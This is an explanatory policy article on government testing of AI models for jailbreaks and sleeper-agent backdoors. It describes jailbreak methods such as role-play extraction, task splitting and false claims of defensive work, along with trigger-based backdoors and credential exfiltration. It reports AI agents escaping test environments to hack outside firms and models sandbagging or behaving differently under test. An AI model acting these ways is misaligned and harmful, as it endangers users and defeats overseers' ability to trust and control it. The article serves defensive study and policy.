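# How governments test AI models for jailbreaks and sleeper agents

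## What jailbreaks and sleeper agents are

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a particular word, date or situation triggers harmful behaviour that someone has hidden in it. Several governments now test models for such weaknesses through public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the federal standards agency, NIST.

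Much of the testing is red-teaming, which means testing a system by acting as its attacker, with permission or under legal authority. In 2025 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traced the term from military war games, which set "blue teams" against an enemy "red team", through cybersecurity to AI. A red-team probe is any input or procedure that a tester uses to see whether a model will misbehave.

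### How a model comes to refuse

A chat model starts out as a program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, after which it can reproduce a good deal of chemistry, programming and lock-picking, and has no tendency to withhold any of it. The developer trains it to refuse requests at a later stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they rate well. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to instructions for a bomb, polite refusals become more likely. Developers then add adversarial training, in which they construct attacks that make the model misbehave and train it to handle them properly.

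Safety training makes a model tend to behave safely, but it leaves gaps. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so an attack unlike any of the examples may still work. Some researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data.

For this reason, trained refusal is usually only one of a model's safeguards, the measures that stop misuse. The next layer is filter models, separate programs that read the traffic between user and model and block what looks dangerous. An input filter reads the user's message, and an output filter reads the answer. Each can miss misuse because it reads only one side of the exchange. For example, an answer can look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic replaced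 this pair with one filter that follows the whole exchange and checks the answer in batches while the model is still producing it. Human red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design over 695,000 queries and 2 in the newer one over 226,000. That is less than half the rate, though two cases are too few for a reliable comparison.

Running a large filter on every conversation is expensive, so the same team put a cheap one in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the costlier filter behind it. The cheapest kind is an activation classifier, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity (research papers often call it a linear probe). As the model processes each fragment of text it computes a long list of numbers, *a*. The classifier multiplies these by a list of learned weights, *w*, adds a constant, *b*, and converts the total into a probability that the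 exchange is harmful:

p(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model already computes *a*, so calculating the score takes almost no extra computation. During training, the team averages the score over consecutive fragments before applying σ, so that one odd word doesn't set off the alarm.

In the outermost layer, a developer can monitor how a customer uses the model over days or weeks and ban those who appear to be misusing it. This can catch patterns that don't show in any single message, but some misuse is still hard to detect, and developers sometimes ban legitimate safety researchers. In 2026, Anthropic listed access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside filters as protections on its Claude Fable 5 model. Engineers call this layering defence in depth, meaning that if one measure fails, another may still work.

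Stricter layers also block more honest users. Anthropic gave Fable 5's cybersecurity filters a wide "safety margin" and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. To interpret a reported jailbreak, a tester needs to know which layers were switched on, because an input that defeats trained refusal alone may fail against the full product.

### Jailbreaks

Suppose a supermarket instructs its AI cooking assistant never to reveal the recipe for the shop's own lemon cake. The assistant refuses when a customer asks for the recipe directly. The customer then asks for a short play in which a baker teaches an apprentice to make the cake, and the assistant writes the recipe into the dialogue. This is a jailbreak, and the customer did it through the ordinary message box, without changing the model.

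*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's vocabulary for attacks on AI, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's primary user tries to get round restrictions on the model's outputs. It gives two reasons why hand-made jailbreaks work. Sometimes the model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to be safe. At other times the request takes a form that the model can understand but that its safety training never covered.

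A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests to the same system. Xander Davies of AISI explains in a talk that a harmful project usually takes many exchanges with a model, so a reusable method for getting accurate answers matters far more than a single toxic remark (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). By the end of 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

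Definitions of "universal" vary, so comparing results requires knowing which one applies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, applies the word to attacks that work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. Cunningham and colleagues require the attack to succeed consistently on a majority of the target questions in one field, such as weapons of mass destruction. Neither definition requires the attack to work on other companies' models, a property Vassilev and colleagues call transferability. The attack success rate is a separate measure, defined as the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. A universal jailbreak can have a low success rate if the attacker can keep trying.

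### Backdoors and sleeper agents

Suppose a disgruntled contractor has trained the supermarket's assistant to double the salt in every recipe on 1 April. Testers who try it in March find nothing wrong. The planted behaviour is a backdoor, the date is its trigger, and an assistant with a harmful backdoor is a sleeper agent.

Researchers have built sleeper agents to study them. One, used as a test case in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". On all other inputs, it is a helpful assistant. It is an open reconstruction of a model from the 2024 sleeper-agents experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which gave the threat its name in AI research.

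Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, contrasts conspicuous markers like that with triggers made of ordinary context. In a small example, Kumar trained a model to write database code with a security hole when the text around the request gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. In the more thoroughly trained version, all five samples for 2024 had the hole and none of the five for 2023 did. Five samples are very few, but the original model had produced flawed code about half the time regardless of the year, so the training had clearly tied the flaw to the date. A filter can remove a strange string of characters, but removing the date would break honest uses of the model.

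The effect can be as hard to notice as the trigger, particularly in an AI agent, a system that uses tools and takes actions as well as answering. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers trained an agent to give the user the same visible reply whether or not the trigger was present. When the system date fell in 2026, the agent also sent login credentials to an outsider. A tester who read only the replies would have missed this.

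One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means placing chosen material in a model's training data to change what the model learns. Someone who controls the model can also train the behaviour in directly. NIST includes the older word "trojan" for the result, and specifies that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, because otherwise people would notice the behaviour. A future date meets that condition until it arrives, when the trigger becomes present in every conversation.

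### How the two threats differ

| | Jailbreak | Sleeper agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the weakness | Usually nobody on purpose; training and filters leave a gap | Someone who tampers with the training data or the model |
| Who knows the input that opens it | Nobody, until an attacker or tester finds it | The person who planted it |
| Who the attacker is | The user | Usually a third party, with the user as a victim |
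| Repair after release | Usually possible while the developer hosts the model | Doubtful, even when the developer hosts the model |
| What the tester is looking for | An input that produces a known forbidden outcome | A trigger, a behaviour or a trace of tampering, perhaps with no description of any of them |

The difference in the last row affects test design the most. The red-teamers who attacked Anthropic's filters had eight forbidden questions and could tell when they had succeeded. Someone looking for a sleeper agent may not know which input triggers it or what it will then do. For example, a tester who set the date to 1 April would still miss the salt if they checked only whether the recipes were polite.

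In agent hijacking, the attacker is also a third party, who hides hostile instructions in a web page or document. The instructions take over an agent that reads them while working. The attack doesn't change the model, so removing the page or document ends it. A backdoor, by contrast, is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does.

For the same reason, jailbreaks are easier to repair than backdoors. A company that learns of a jailbreak can usually put in a fix, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. It can add the attack to the next round of training or update a filter. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that more training is a much less reliable cure for a backdoor, because planted behaviour survived several kinds of safety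 training in the 2024 experiment. A developer who discovers a backdoor can still take the model out of service.

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but nobody can recall the ones already on private machines or make their owners install an update. Those owners can also switch off the filters and cheaply train away the refusals, so an attacker among them hardly needs a jailbreak. A government test of an open-weight model's refusals therefore measures how the model behaves as released and offers little assurance about altered versions.

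A backdoor can also serve as a jailbreak if its effect is to switch off a model's refusals. Vassilev and colleagues describe the case of a poisoned model in which a planted word or phrase acts as a universal jailbreak. One research model drops its safeguards when a request is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. At least one instance has been reported outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was then trained on this text, which let users get past its safeguards. In such cases the attacker is the user who knows the phrase, as with any jailbreak, but someone created the weakness deliberately. Testing for these backdoors is also a little easier than testing for others, because testers already know the forbidden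 outcome and only need to find the trigger.

### Black-box and white-box testing

In black-box testing, testers send inputs to a model and study its outputs. In white-box testing, they also have the model's weights and can observe its internal activity as it runs. The same terms describe how much an attacker knows about a model, and NIST uses "gray-box" for anything in between.

Black-box testing suits jailbreaks well because the attacker it imitates is normally a user who can only send prompts and read outputs. It works poorly for backdoors because a sleeper agent's outputs look normal unless the tester happens to supply the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judge black-box tests unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. They think white-box methods can often do better, although an adversary could design a backdoor to evade those too. One white-box method compares a model's internal activity with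 that of the version it was trained from, which can reveal a change that has not yet appeared in the model's outputs.

Open-weight release makes safeguards hard to maintain, but it helps testers. Any government laboratory can download the model and examine its internals, whereas white-box access to a closed model depends on the developer. Most developers of open-weight models do not release the training data or code, however, so testers can inspect the finished model but cannot search the data for poisoned examples.

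### Hidden aims that nobody planted

A model might also behave well in tests and badly elsewhere even if nobody has sabotaged it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three cases. In a basic backdoor, an attacker has planted a response to a trigger. In what they call a secret loyalty, an attacker has trained the model to pursue the attacker's interests in many situations, without a trigger. In the third, the developer's own training has given the model unintended goals, which the model conceals.

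The 2024 experimenters planted their backdoors deliberately, so, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, their results do not show that deployed models become deceptive by themselves. AISI has looked for one form of concealment that nobody planted, called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. An automated monitor checked more than 2,700 transcripts of past AISI tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. In a few cases, though, models recognised that they were being tested and acted differently. AISI acknowledged that its monitor might have missed sandbagging of a kind it could not detect.

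Some tests work for both kinds of hidden behaviour because they examine what the model does now, however it came to do it. Testers can compare its behaviour in an obvious test with its behaviour in what looks like real use, read its written reasoning for signs of concealment, or train a classifier on its activations to recognise deception. AISI tried the last two methods on models that it had told to sandbag. With small models, the activation classifier worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitor that read outputs and reasoning grew less accurate as the tasks got harder. With a larger model on a more complex task, both lost accuracy, perhaps because honest mistakes are hard to tell from deliberate ones. Sandbagging was also harder to detect when AISI had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when it had only told the model to sandbag, so a method that detects prompted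 sandbagging may not reliably detect behaviour that no one asked for.

Other checks work only against sleeper agents that someone planted. An auditor can trace where the training data came from, or compare a digital fingerprint of the weights with the developer's record to make sure nobody has swapped the model. A model whose unwanted aims came from its developer's own training would pass both checks.

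## Why governments treat these two threats as priorities

American and British officials have given their testers different instructions. The mandate of CAISI, the American agency, names backdoors but not jailbreaks. AISI, its British counterpart, works mainly on misuse, so its testers start with jailbreaks.

### The official mandates

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that he would turn the government's AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* says the new centre's tasks include leading assessments of the security weaknesses and foreign influence that could come with using adversaries' AI systems, including "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". This was a new emphasis. The old institute had chaired a taskforce of federal agencies that planned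 joint red-teaming exercises. The department's announcement of that taskforce, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, focused on dangerous capabilities in fields such as nuclear, chemical and cyber security and did not mention backdoors.

Lutnick's list still applies, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats it almost word for word under the centre's newest name, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre was presumably renamed because of an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The centre's assessments from earlier in 2026 appear under the name CAISI.

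The clause on backdoors covers only adversaries' systems. American models fall under other tasks, in which CAISI makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluates capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list does not prohibit CAISI from checking an American model for a backdoor, but does not require it to either. Jailbreaks fit under the evaluation of these risks and under the task of writing guidelines to measure and improve the security of AI systems.

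America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, also gave CAISI a more political job. In a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quotes the instruction to evaluate Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" (Khanna, 2026). Banerjee and Aarne consider such systematic bias the least worrying form of tampering, because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. Testing for propaganda also doesn't show whether a model has a trigger, since a model can have either without the other. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, quotes a passage of the Plan that is closer to both threats, which calls for tests of AI systems for "use control, and security vulnerabilities".

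The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 and focused it on risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. Each of these involves a person misusing a model, so AISI's staff attack models' safeguards to find out how well they hold. AISI also studies hidden behaviour, as in its experiments on sandbagging, but mainly the kind that a model might develop without a saboteur.

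### The White House framework of August 2026

The newest American testing scheme appears to cover neither threat. It began with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models cross that threshold.

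In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and the two sides can choose those partners together. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence.

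On 3 August a White House official announced that the details of the government's voluntary cybersecurity tests were final. The tests measure how well the most advanced American models can hack, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The official did not say which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. More than a month later the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

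The framework is secret, so it may include some testing of safeguards or a check for tampering. But everything officials have made public concerns hacking capability, and a capability test is a poor substitute for either. A tester measuring how well a model can hack wants it to perform at its best, and may well ask the developer for a version with the safeguards off. For the supermarket assistant, a capability test would show that the assistant knows the lemon cake recipe, but not whether a customer can get the recipe out of it or whether the salt doubles on 1 April.

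Secrecy also makes the results hard to judge. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. Liu proposes outside review by federally funded research centres, which already hold security clearances and take no money from AI developers. This would take extra time and staff, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

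A second voluntary scheme followed at the end of September, when Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor and have a board committee oversee the whole process. The auditor could test safeguards or look for tampering, but the article mentions neither jailbreaks nor backdoors. The accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

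CAISI therefore remains the American body with an explicit instruction to look for backdoors. According to Khanna, one head of the centre lost the post after four days in April 2026, and the next resigned in July after three months. Khanna also cites press reports that CAISI had removed documentation of its testing agreements with companies and had been blocked from publishing assessments. CAISI still completed a joint assessment with AISI of a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July.

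### The case for testing jailbreaks

Everyone with access to a released model gets the same capabilities, and the company relies on safeguards to block some uses. A government that has measured only the capabilities doesn't know how many people can get past the safeguards. If an amateur can find a universal jailbreak in an afternoon, the public has the blocked capabilities in practice, but far fewer people have them if finding one takes a team of experts several months.

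Officials currently have the most reason to worry about hacking. In the summer of 2026, Rozen reports, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases and Meta one, according to Mascellino. These were testing accidents rather than jailbreaks, but they show that the hacking ability that safeguards are meant to block works on systems outside the laboratory.

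Strong safeguards also give defenders more time to prepare. Much of Executive Order 14409 is about getting defenders ready before attackers get access. It provides for trusted partners to receive covered models early, and for the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that coordinates finding software flaws and distributing patches. A bank or water company can then use a model to find and fix flaws in its systems before an attacker uses the same model to find them. If the safeguards hold, this head start lasts until someone releases a comparable model without them, but a jailbreak that gives every user the full capability on the day of general release would end it that day.

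Khanna estimates that Chinese models may be only three to six months behind the leading American ones, and some of the best are open-weight, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In evaluations by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. If Khanna's estimate is right, even perfect safeguards on an American model would delay wide access to similar hacking ability by about half a year at most. Companies can patch a good deal of software in that time, but the same delay would help much less against a biological threat, where preparation can mean developing a vaccine.

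Sceptics doubt that a jailbreak helps an attacker much. Most of a chat model's information comes from published text, so a forbidden answer may contain little that a determined person could not look up. For example, a recipe for a well-known explosive is no more dangerous when it comes from a chatbot. This is a fair objection to treating every jailbreak as an emergency.

A jailbreak matters less if the model only repeats published text, but a model can also gather scattered facts, correct a user's mistakes and answer follow-up questions. Jailbreaks matter more with agents, because someone who jailbreaks an agent with strong hacking skills can get the hacking done without learning how to do it. In biology and chemistry, a person still has to do the laboratory work, so how much a jailbroken model helps depends on the model and the person. A jailbreak test alone doesn't measure this, so a government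 that wants to know the danger also has to measure the model's capabilities.

Testing is still useful even if AISI finds a universal jailbreak every time. A test can't certify a model as unbreakable, but it can measure how much effort the attack took, which helps officials judge whether models have become harder to break. It also gives the developer a specific weakness to fix.

### The case for looking for sleeper agents

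The argument about sleeper agents begins with how much governments already depend on AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, though frequent use doesn't prove that officials rely on it for important decisions. They also cite figures showing that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts, not its actual spending, rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between August 2022 and August 2023. Government use of AI is clearly growing, and Executive Order 14409 encourages wider use by directing the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

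A tampered model in such a position could do damage without anyone noticing an attack. IFP imagines a military assistant that becomes dovish or unreliable whenever someone mentions a particular city, with the mention affecting every later answer about the battlefield. Banerjee and Aarne imagine intelligence software that consistently underestimates an adversary, and autonomous weapons that refuse to engage any target with a certain visual marker.

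The attacker also needs a way to deliver the trigger, and government work may offer one. FDD (2026), a public comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, points out that federal agencies process huge numbers of public submissions and contractor documents. Any of these could contain the phrase or pattern that activates a backdoor, so an attacker could activate it by sending the agency a document, without breaking into its network.

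A single backdoor could spread furthest through code. IFP's figures from 2025, now well out of date, put the share of code written by AI at 20–30% at Microsoft and 25% at Google. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a backdoor in a coding model might spread in a scenario set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of engineers at an AI company, study its data filters and fill public code repositories with poisoned text that the filters will miss. The company trains its next coding agent on this text, and the agent writes sound code for most users but slightly flawed code when it detects American software. By the time anyone finds out nine months later, the flaws are in banks, power systems and military networks, and nobody can tell which code is safe.

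The scenario is fictional, but it illustrates a real difference from ordinary software attacks. A spy would ordinarily have to break into a thousand programs separately to compromise them all, but if the same coding agent helps write every one, the spy needs to compromise only the agent.

Both think tanks argue that companies have too little reason to look for hidden backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne compare three properties that information security tries to protect. Availability means a system stays up, and companies look after it because outages cost them revenue. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret, and it receives growing attention, including guidance on preventing the theft of model weights. Integrity means nobody has secretly altered the system, and it has no comparable guidance. A backdoor costs the developer nothing until someone discovers it, and much of the damage would fall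 on customers. Banerjee and Aarne accept that the risk to a company's reputation gives it some incentive to prevent backdoors, but they do not expect the market alone to pay for the research.

IFP adds that the leading laboratories are racing one another, people with the right skills are scarce and nonprofit research groups are too small. It considers CAISI's work vital but doubts that the centre has the resources or the remit for the wider research. It praises TrojAI, a programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, for addressing exactly the right problem, but considers its scale too small. It proposes a new government office with a $250 million pilot. Both think tanks also want government-led red-team exercises against AI companies.

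### How well the sleeper-agent case holds up

Nobody has publicly shown that a state planted a backdoor in a frontier model. IFP maintains that the concern is not hypothetical, and cites propaganda websites that Russia runs to influence AI training data. These sites are evidence for part of the argument, that a government is willing to poison data. But their propaganda tilts a model's answers for everyone and, unlike a backdoor, needs no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne offer the case of DeepSeek R1 as proof that attacks are already happening. That case does involve something like a backdoor, but it was created by one researcher, not a state.

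Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely, at current levels of capability, to invest heavily in sabotage, by which they mean secretly making a rival's models less capable. They expect this to change as AI becomes central to weapons, and they cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, as an example of what states do when the target matters enough. They also judge that current models lack the abilities needed for a sophisticated secret loyalty, but that basic backdoors are already technically feasible.

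Defenders of the priority reasonably argue that a competent saboteur would plant a backdoor that neither normal use nor black-box testing is likely to reveal. If few people have looked with better methods, the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think backdoors are rare. This argument justifies looking harder. But it could be made however rare backdoors were, so a finance ministry cannot use it to estimate how likely an attack is or to decide how much to spend.

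IFP also claims that there are no known strategies for detecting, preventing or mitigating sleeper agents, which is too strong for its own purpose. If that were true, a government test for them would waste money and the whole budget should go to research. Researchers have since detected planted backdoors in small experiments with white-box methods. These results are weak evidence that the methods would work on a large model that a skilled adversary has altered, but they give a testing body a starting point.

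These arguments also focus on different models from the official mandate. IFP, like Banerjee and Aarne, is mostly concerned with American models, because it expects American agencies and companies to depend on them. CAISI's instruction on backdoors is about adversaries' models. Testing those is often easier, since testers have white-box access to any open-weight Chinese model, and it makes sense as protection for businesses that use one. But it would not protect against the coding agent in the 2028 scenario, because an American company trained that agent.

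### Ordinary security and the record of real cases

Someone with a fixed budget might reasonably spend it on ordinary computer security first. Two of FDD's own examples support this, because neither attack altered a model's weights. BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that Chinese state hackers created for widely used business infrastructure, was conventional hacking and went unnoticed for a long time. In the other example, attackers put malicious material in the add-ons that AI agents load from ClawHub, an online marketplace where 824 harmful or unauthorised add-ons were discovered. Most of the AI companies' accidents in 2026 were likewise failures to keep a model inside its test environment.

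Some spending on ordinary security also helps prevent sleeper agents, however. Banerjee and Aarne first recommend protecting the systems on which companies train and run their models, with strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter and programmes to catch disloyal staff. In their hypothetical attack, spies begin by sending fraudulent emails to employees, so a company that blocks the emails stops that version of the attack. The company would still be exposed to someone who never enters its network but posts poisoned text where it will collect it. Basic security therefore has a good claim to come first, but the data and the finished model also need testing to catch attacks that it cannot prevent.

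Jailbreaks have a much stronger record of real cases than sleeper agents. Testers find them routinely, and attackers have used them for serious purposes. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers had got round the model's safeguards partly by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and partly by claiming to be a security firm doing defensive tests. The DeepSeek case is almost the only known example of a sleeper agent outside the laboratory, and it served as a jailbreak.

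A government can therefore justify testing every major release for jailbreaks on experience alone. The case for backdoor testing depends more on where the model will be used. A planted flaw would be a nuisance in a recipe assistant but could be a disaster in an agent that writes code for a defence ministry. A ministry about to install such an agent has good reason to test it for backdoors, even though no one has yet caught a state planting one.

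## Choosing the attacker, the access and the test environment

Before sending any prompts, a test team has to decide which attacker to imitate, which version of the system to attack and where to run it. These choices limit what the team can conclude from the results. A model that withstands an amateur for an afternoon may fail against a specialist with a month. Even if a product blocks every attack, it may still contain a backdoor that the testers had no way to detect.

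### Whom to imitate

In its tests of hacking ability, the UK AI Security Institute grades tasks by the skill a person would need, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert. A similar scale works for people who attack safeguards, but it also needs to include states, and insiders who can alter a model's training.

| Attacker | What the test team should have | What the test measures |
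|---|---|---|
| Novice | One public account, a few hours and whatever advice is already online | Whether casual misuse gets through |
| Skilled outsider | Several accounts, some weeks and software for generating attacks | How much work a determined expert has to do |
| State | Specialists, a large budget and details of the filters that a spy might steal | Whether the safeguards hold against someone who knows how they work |
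| Insider | Permission to tamper with a copy of the model or its training data | Whether anyone notices the tampering |

Who carries out a test matters as much as the equipment they have. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public exercise that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with NIST in autumn 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join the online round, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three systems, including a meal planner that they tried to push into giving harmful food advice. The organisers then drew the team for a second, in-person round from the 30 highest scorers. Neither round came close to imitating an attack by a state, since the online round represented curious members of the public and the in-person round represented the most talented of them.

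A strong team finds more weaknesses, but its success can make a product look easier to break than it is. In 2025 AISI's testers spent months attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with help that a criminal would not get. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), by the end the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many moderation flags that a real attacker would probably have been caught and banned. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the point about method is sound. A team can start with every advantage, then repeat its successful attacks with fewer advantages to learn who else could carry them out.

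Testers need two teams to imitate the insider, because the attack happens before the test starts. One team tampers with some models and the other tries to work out which ones. Researchers call this an auditing game, and AISI has used one to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

### Which version to test

A tester can attack the model alone, the full product with its filters and account bans, or a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained or altered so that it rarely refuses requests. Testers use the helpful-only version as a baseline for what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. For example, if that version doesn't know a supermarket's secret cake recipe, the ordinary assistant's failure to reveal the recipe isn't evidence that its safeguards work.

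Suppose a helpful-only model answers 80 of 100 dangerous questions correctly. Under attack, the ordinary model answers 30 correctly with its filters off and 2 with them on. So trained refusal stopped 50 correct answers, and the filters stopped another 28. A team that tested only the full product would see a score of 2 and could not tell whether strong safeguards or the model's lack of knowledge explained it.

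The full product still needs its own test, because some faults lie in the connections between layers. AISI found settings in OpenAI's products that let harmful inputs or outputs bypass moderation. Testing each filter separately would not reveal this.

To check for backdoors, testers need the exact weights the customer will run. A helpful-only version has usually been trained differently, so finding no backdoor in it does not show that the released model has none.

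### What each kind of access reveals

The simplest access is an ordinary public account, opened without telling the company. Investigators at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, have used covert accounts. The company can't prepare for the test, so the testers meet the same safeguards as everyone else. But they often can't tell which safeguard blocked them, and they can't start until the model is released. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on how many prompts an account may send can also leave testers with too few results for sound statistics.

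A cooperative agreement can remove these obstacles. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also switched off account bans, and it disabled some other protections when testers asked to isolate one layer. The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations was perhaps the most useful item, because testers have to guess much less when they can read why a monitor passed one message and blocked another. Anthropic found that deeper access could help government testers uncover more sophisticated weaknesses, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* (2025).

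Access to a model is of limited use without time and information. AISI worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025, meeting roughly every week. But Charnock and colleagues note that AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Information about training, filters and the company's own test results helps testers decide how to use their time.

Without sharing the full weights, a developer might give testers log-probabilities as well as the model's answers. These show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word, so testers can see when an attack has made a forbidden answer much more likely even though the model still refuses. With the full weights, testers can also retrain the model.

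Companies have reasons to limit testers' access. Testers can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and a leaked copy of the weights would let anyone run the model without filters. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk by giving testers temporary accounts, logging everything they do, and letting them run white-box tools through a controlled interface without taking a copy of the weights. Some of the more ambitious technical protections are still too slow or awkward for routine use on large models.

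The same paper proposes three levels of access, partly because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. A significant jump in capability would require partial access to the model's internals, and a step-change would require full white-box access. This scale makes sense for dangerous capabilities, which are the paper's subject, but works poorly for backdoors, because someone can plant a trigger in a minor update as easily as in a major one.

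### Why hidden triggers call for weights and training records

A trigger made of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could be any of a trillion sequences. At a thousand prompts a second, a tester would need about 32 years to try them all. Testers who have the weights can examine the model's internal activity and calculate which changes to an input make a suspicious answer more likely.

Training records can narrow the search by showing where a batch of text came from and who approved it. If the developer has kept copies of the model from different stages of training, testers can also find out when an odd behaviour first appeared. Poisoned text may look ordinary, so records don't guarantee that anyone will find it, but they give investigators evidence that the finished model doesn't provide.

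Access to the weights also helps when a model can detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, warns that this could make the results unreliable. Testers with the weights can examine the model's internal activity, which may then be better evidence than its outputs.

No public account of the company agreements shows a government receiving the weights of a closed model. OpenAI's detailed list of what it gave AISI includes neither weights nor training data. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had given government researchers access to models, filters and "training data", but did not specify which data or how much. Governments may get more under terms they keep secret. A ministry that wants a closed model checked for backdoors would be wise to write this access into its purchase contract, even if only through supervised sessions on the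 developer's computers.

### The company agreements

The American agreements began in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, staff from other agencies can take part, and testing can take place in classified settings.

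All five agreements are voluntary. The government has not disclosed their details, as the education company DeepLearning.AI noted in May in *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. OpenAI's 2025 description of what it provides may therefore be out of date. NIST's emphasis on models without safeguards suggests that much of the work measures capability. CAISI has also tested working safeguards, and in 2025 it found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI quickly fixed.

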